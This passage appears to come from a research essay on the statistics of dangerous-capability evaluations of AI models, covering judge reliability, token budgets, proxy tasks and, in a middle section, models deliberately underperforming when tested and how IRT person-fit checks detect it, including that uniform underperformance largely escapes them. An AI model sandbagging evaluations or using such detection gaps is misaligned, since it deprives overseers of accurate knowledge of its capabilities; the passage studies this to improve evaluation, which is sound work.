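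Evaluators can also vary the wording of the judge's instructions. Rerunning the judge with the same wording is not enough: in a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu got identical scores from two runs, which would give a perfect retest coefficient however bad the judge was. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, introduced typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into the instructions, and took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, which seems right given how far KR-20 moved in the simulations. The variance between wordings is more useful, and an evaluator can add it to the error variance behind the reported probability. Doing so widens the probability's spread but does not correct an error common to every wording.

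### Weak prompting and tools

An evaluator who uses poor prompts, few tools or a small computing budget will underestimate what people could get the model to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on agent tasks in which prompting and tools mattered much more than the model version. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. The same gain on the 40-task evaluation would turn 16 successes into about 25.

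AISI also found that fixed budgets underestimate newer models the most. If a new model and its predecessor get the same budget, the measured improvement is likely to be smaller than the real one, so a prior for the new model based on its predecessor will be too low.

An evaluator can measure this error by raising the budget and improving the tools until the score stops rising. In AISI's cyberattack tests the score never stopped rising, so even the largest budget gave only a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes its results as a conservative lower bound, because it tried only one agent set-up and a simple way of spending the budget. A developer then needs another reason to stop, such as having matched the resources of likely attackers. Stelling and colleagues quote a safety framework that commits the developer to this standard, and suggest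 that the framework should also state what resources attackers are assumed to have.

The remaining gap can enter the reported probability as an estimate. For the model with 16 successes and a uniform prior, the figures are:

| Percentage points a stronger set-up would add | Chance of being at or above 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

An evaluator who considers these three cases equally likely should report the average, 0.30. The evaluator could instead weight the cases using results from earlier models that were tested first with a basic set-up and later with a better one.

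### Underperformance on purpose

A model might also detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Its average score over repetitions would then be low too, and retesting under the same conditions would again give a low score. Unlike weak prompting, this can leave traces in the pattern of answers.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models. The 5,255 questions tested whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, then looked for answers that did not fit each language model's estimated ability.

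In the three-question test with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, examinees with two correct answers usually miss the hardest question. Missing only the hardest is 7.4 times as likely as missing only the easiest, whatever the examinee's ability. The total is 2 in both cases, so an index based on totals cannot distinguish them. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the whole pattern of answers is. It can detect uneven underperformance, but if a model does worse on every question by the same amount on the ability scale, its answers look like those of an ordinary, weaker model.

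To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave differently from usual during an evaluation, either on every question or only on some. They set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 10% of unaltered models.

| Change in behaviour | Flagged from the answer pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Only in one category of questions | 90% |
| Only when a certain phrase appeared | 97% |
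| On every question | 35% |

Comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with its earlier record caught 84% of the uniform cases. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of all cases. The altered models looked safer than they were because they had instructions to be very cautious and the benchmark rewarded refusals. On a capability test, a similar change would show up as lower ability.

These detection rates probably overstate how often sandbagging would be caught in the cases that matter most. The researchers used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and they note that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. A new model may also have no trustworthy earlier record. A developer can compare it with its predecessor or an earlier stage of training instead, but a drop in ability is harder to see when the new model should be better than either. If the model has underperformed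 since its first test, its record already understates its ability.

A flag is also weaker evidence than the detection rates suggest. If one model in a hundred underperforms unevenly, and the check catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags about 10% of the rest, only about 8% of flagged models are underperforming. A flag is a reason to investigate, for example by training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply.

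Underperformance can enter the reported probability, but only through a guess about how common it is. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that the model is holding back uniformly, and the person-fit check finds nothing unusual. This happens with 65% of models that hold back and 90% of those that don't, so the chance falls only to 7.4%. If the score of such a model reveals nothing about its ability, the developer might give it a 50% chance of being over the threshold. For the model with 16 successes and a uniform prior, the overall chance is then

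0.926 × 0.106 + 0.074 × 0.50 = 0.135

The original figure of 0.106 was just under the one-in-nine limit for clearing the model, and the new figure is above it. The 10% and the 50% are assumptions that nobody has measured, so a developer should publish them next to the result.

### Tasks that stand in for the real danger

Evaluators can't test a model by having it help with a real attack, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions or isolated laboratory problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the evaluation gap between pre-release tests and real-world risks, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses. Its causes include narrow tests, test questions that leaked into the training data, and differences between test conditions and actual use. The gap creates uncertainty but is not evidence that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

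Whether a substitute is good depends on what the evaluator thinks the capability consists of. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper first released in September 2025, argue that every AI evaluation assumes a theory of capability and that most leave it unstated. Reporting the average success rate amounts to assuming classical test theory, in which all questions are equally informative and errors are random. Jo and Wilson think the second assumption fails for AI models, because phrasing, settings and context shift the results systematically:

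result = capability + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and the same writers often write the questions, so the effects of phrasing on scores may not average out. Testing several wordings of each question would reveal part of this error, and an evaluator could add its variance to the reported uncertainty.

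The choice of theory can also change how the same answers are interpreted. Jo and Wilson gave tasks from two benchmarks to seven open models and analysed the results under four theories. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower IRT ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. In another comparison, the models scored much higher for social reasoning under a theory that treated world knowledge as a separate skill than under one that didn't, because some of their mistakes could be attributed to missing knowledge instead.

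For a dangerous capability, such a choice can decide whether the model is over the threshold. Suppose the 40 tasks cover four stages of making a weapon, with ten tasks each, and the model's 16 successes consist of ten on one stage and two on each of the others. Clearing the model may be right if an attacker needs help with every stage. But an attacker who needs help only with the stage where the model succeeded every time could get all of it from the model, and the average of 40% does not show this. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would make the estimate of that average more precise without revealing the problem.

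Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation they hold fixed, and whether other theories give the same conclusion. AISI already states some results in a similar way. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's set-up with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those in its narrow test suite.

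A card makes the assumptions visible but does not show that they are true. Jo and Wilson argue that prediction and a clear theory serve complementary purposes, in response to the view that a benchmark should above all predict real-world outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, prediction matters more, but everybody hopes never to observe the outcome. Good statistics on a benchmark cannot make up for the missing outcome data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the results of their safety benchmarks with under 2% of the questions, but they stress that this doesn't show that the benchmarks predict safety in use.

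The best available evidence would come from harmless tasks that resemble the whole of the dangerous one. Evaluators could have people attempt them with and without the model, and check whether models with higher test scores help more. A few such studies could give a rough idea of how often the test points the wrong way. Suppose 80% of models at or above the 50% threshold are really dangerous, along with 10% of those below it. For the model with 16 successes, the chance of real danger is then

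0.106 × 0.80 + 0.894 × 0.10 = 0.174

With unlimited tasks, the evaluator might establish that the model's true score is below 50%, but the chance of real danger would still be 10%. For now the 80% and 10% would be guesses, because there are too few models and realistic studies to estimate them, so it seems better to keep this error out of the main probability. The developer can report that probability as a statement about the test, and separately give the evidence linking the test to the danger.
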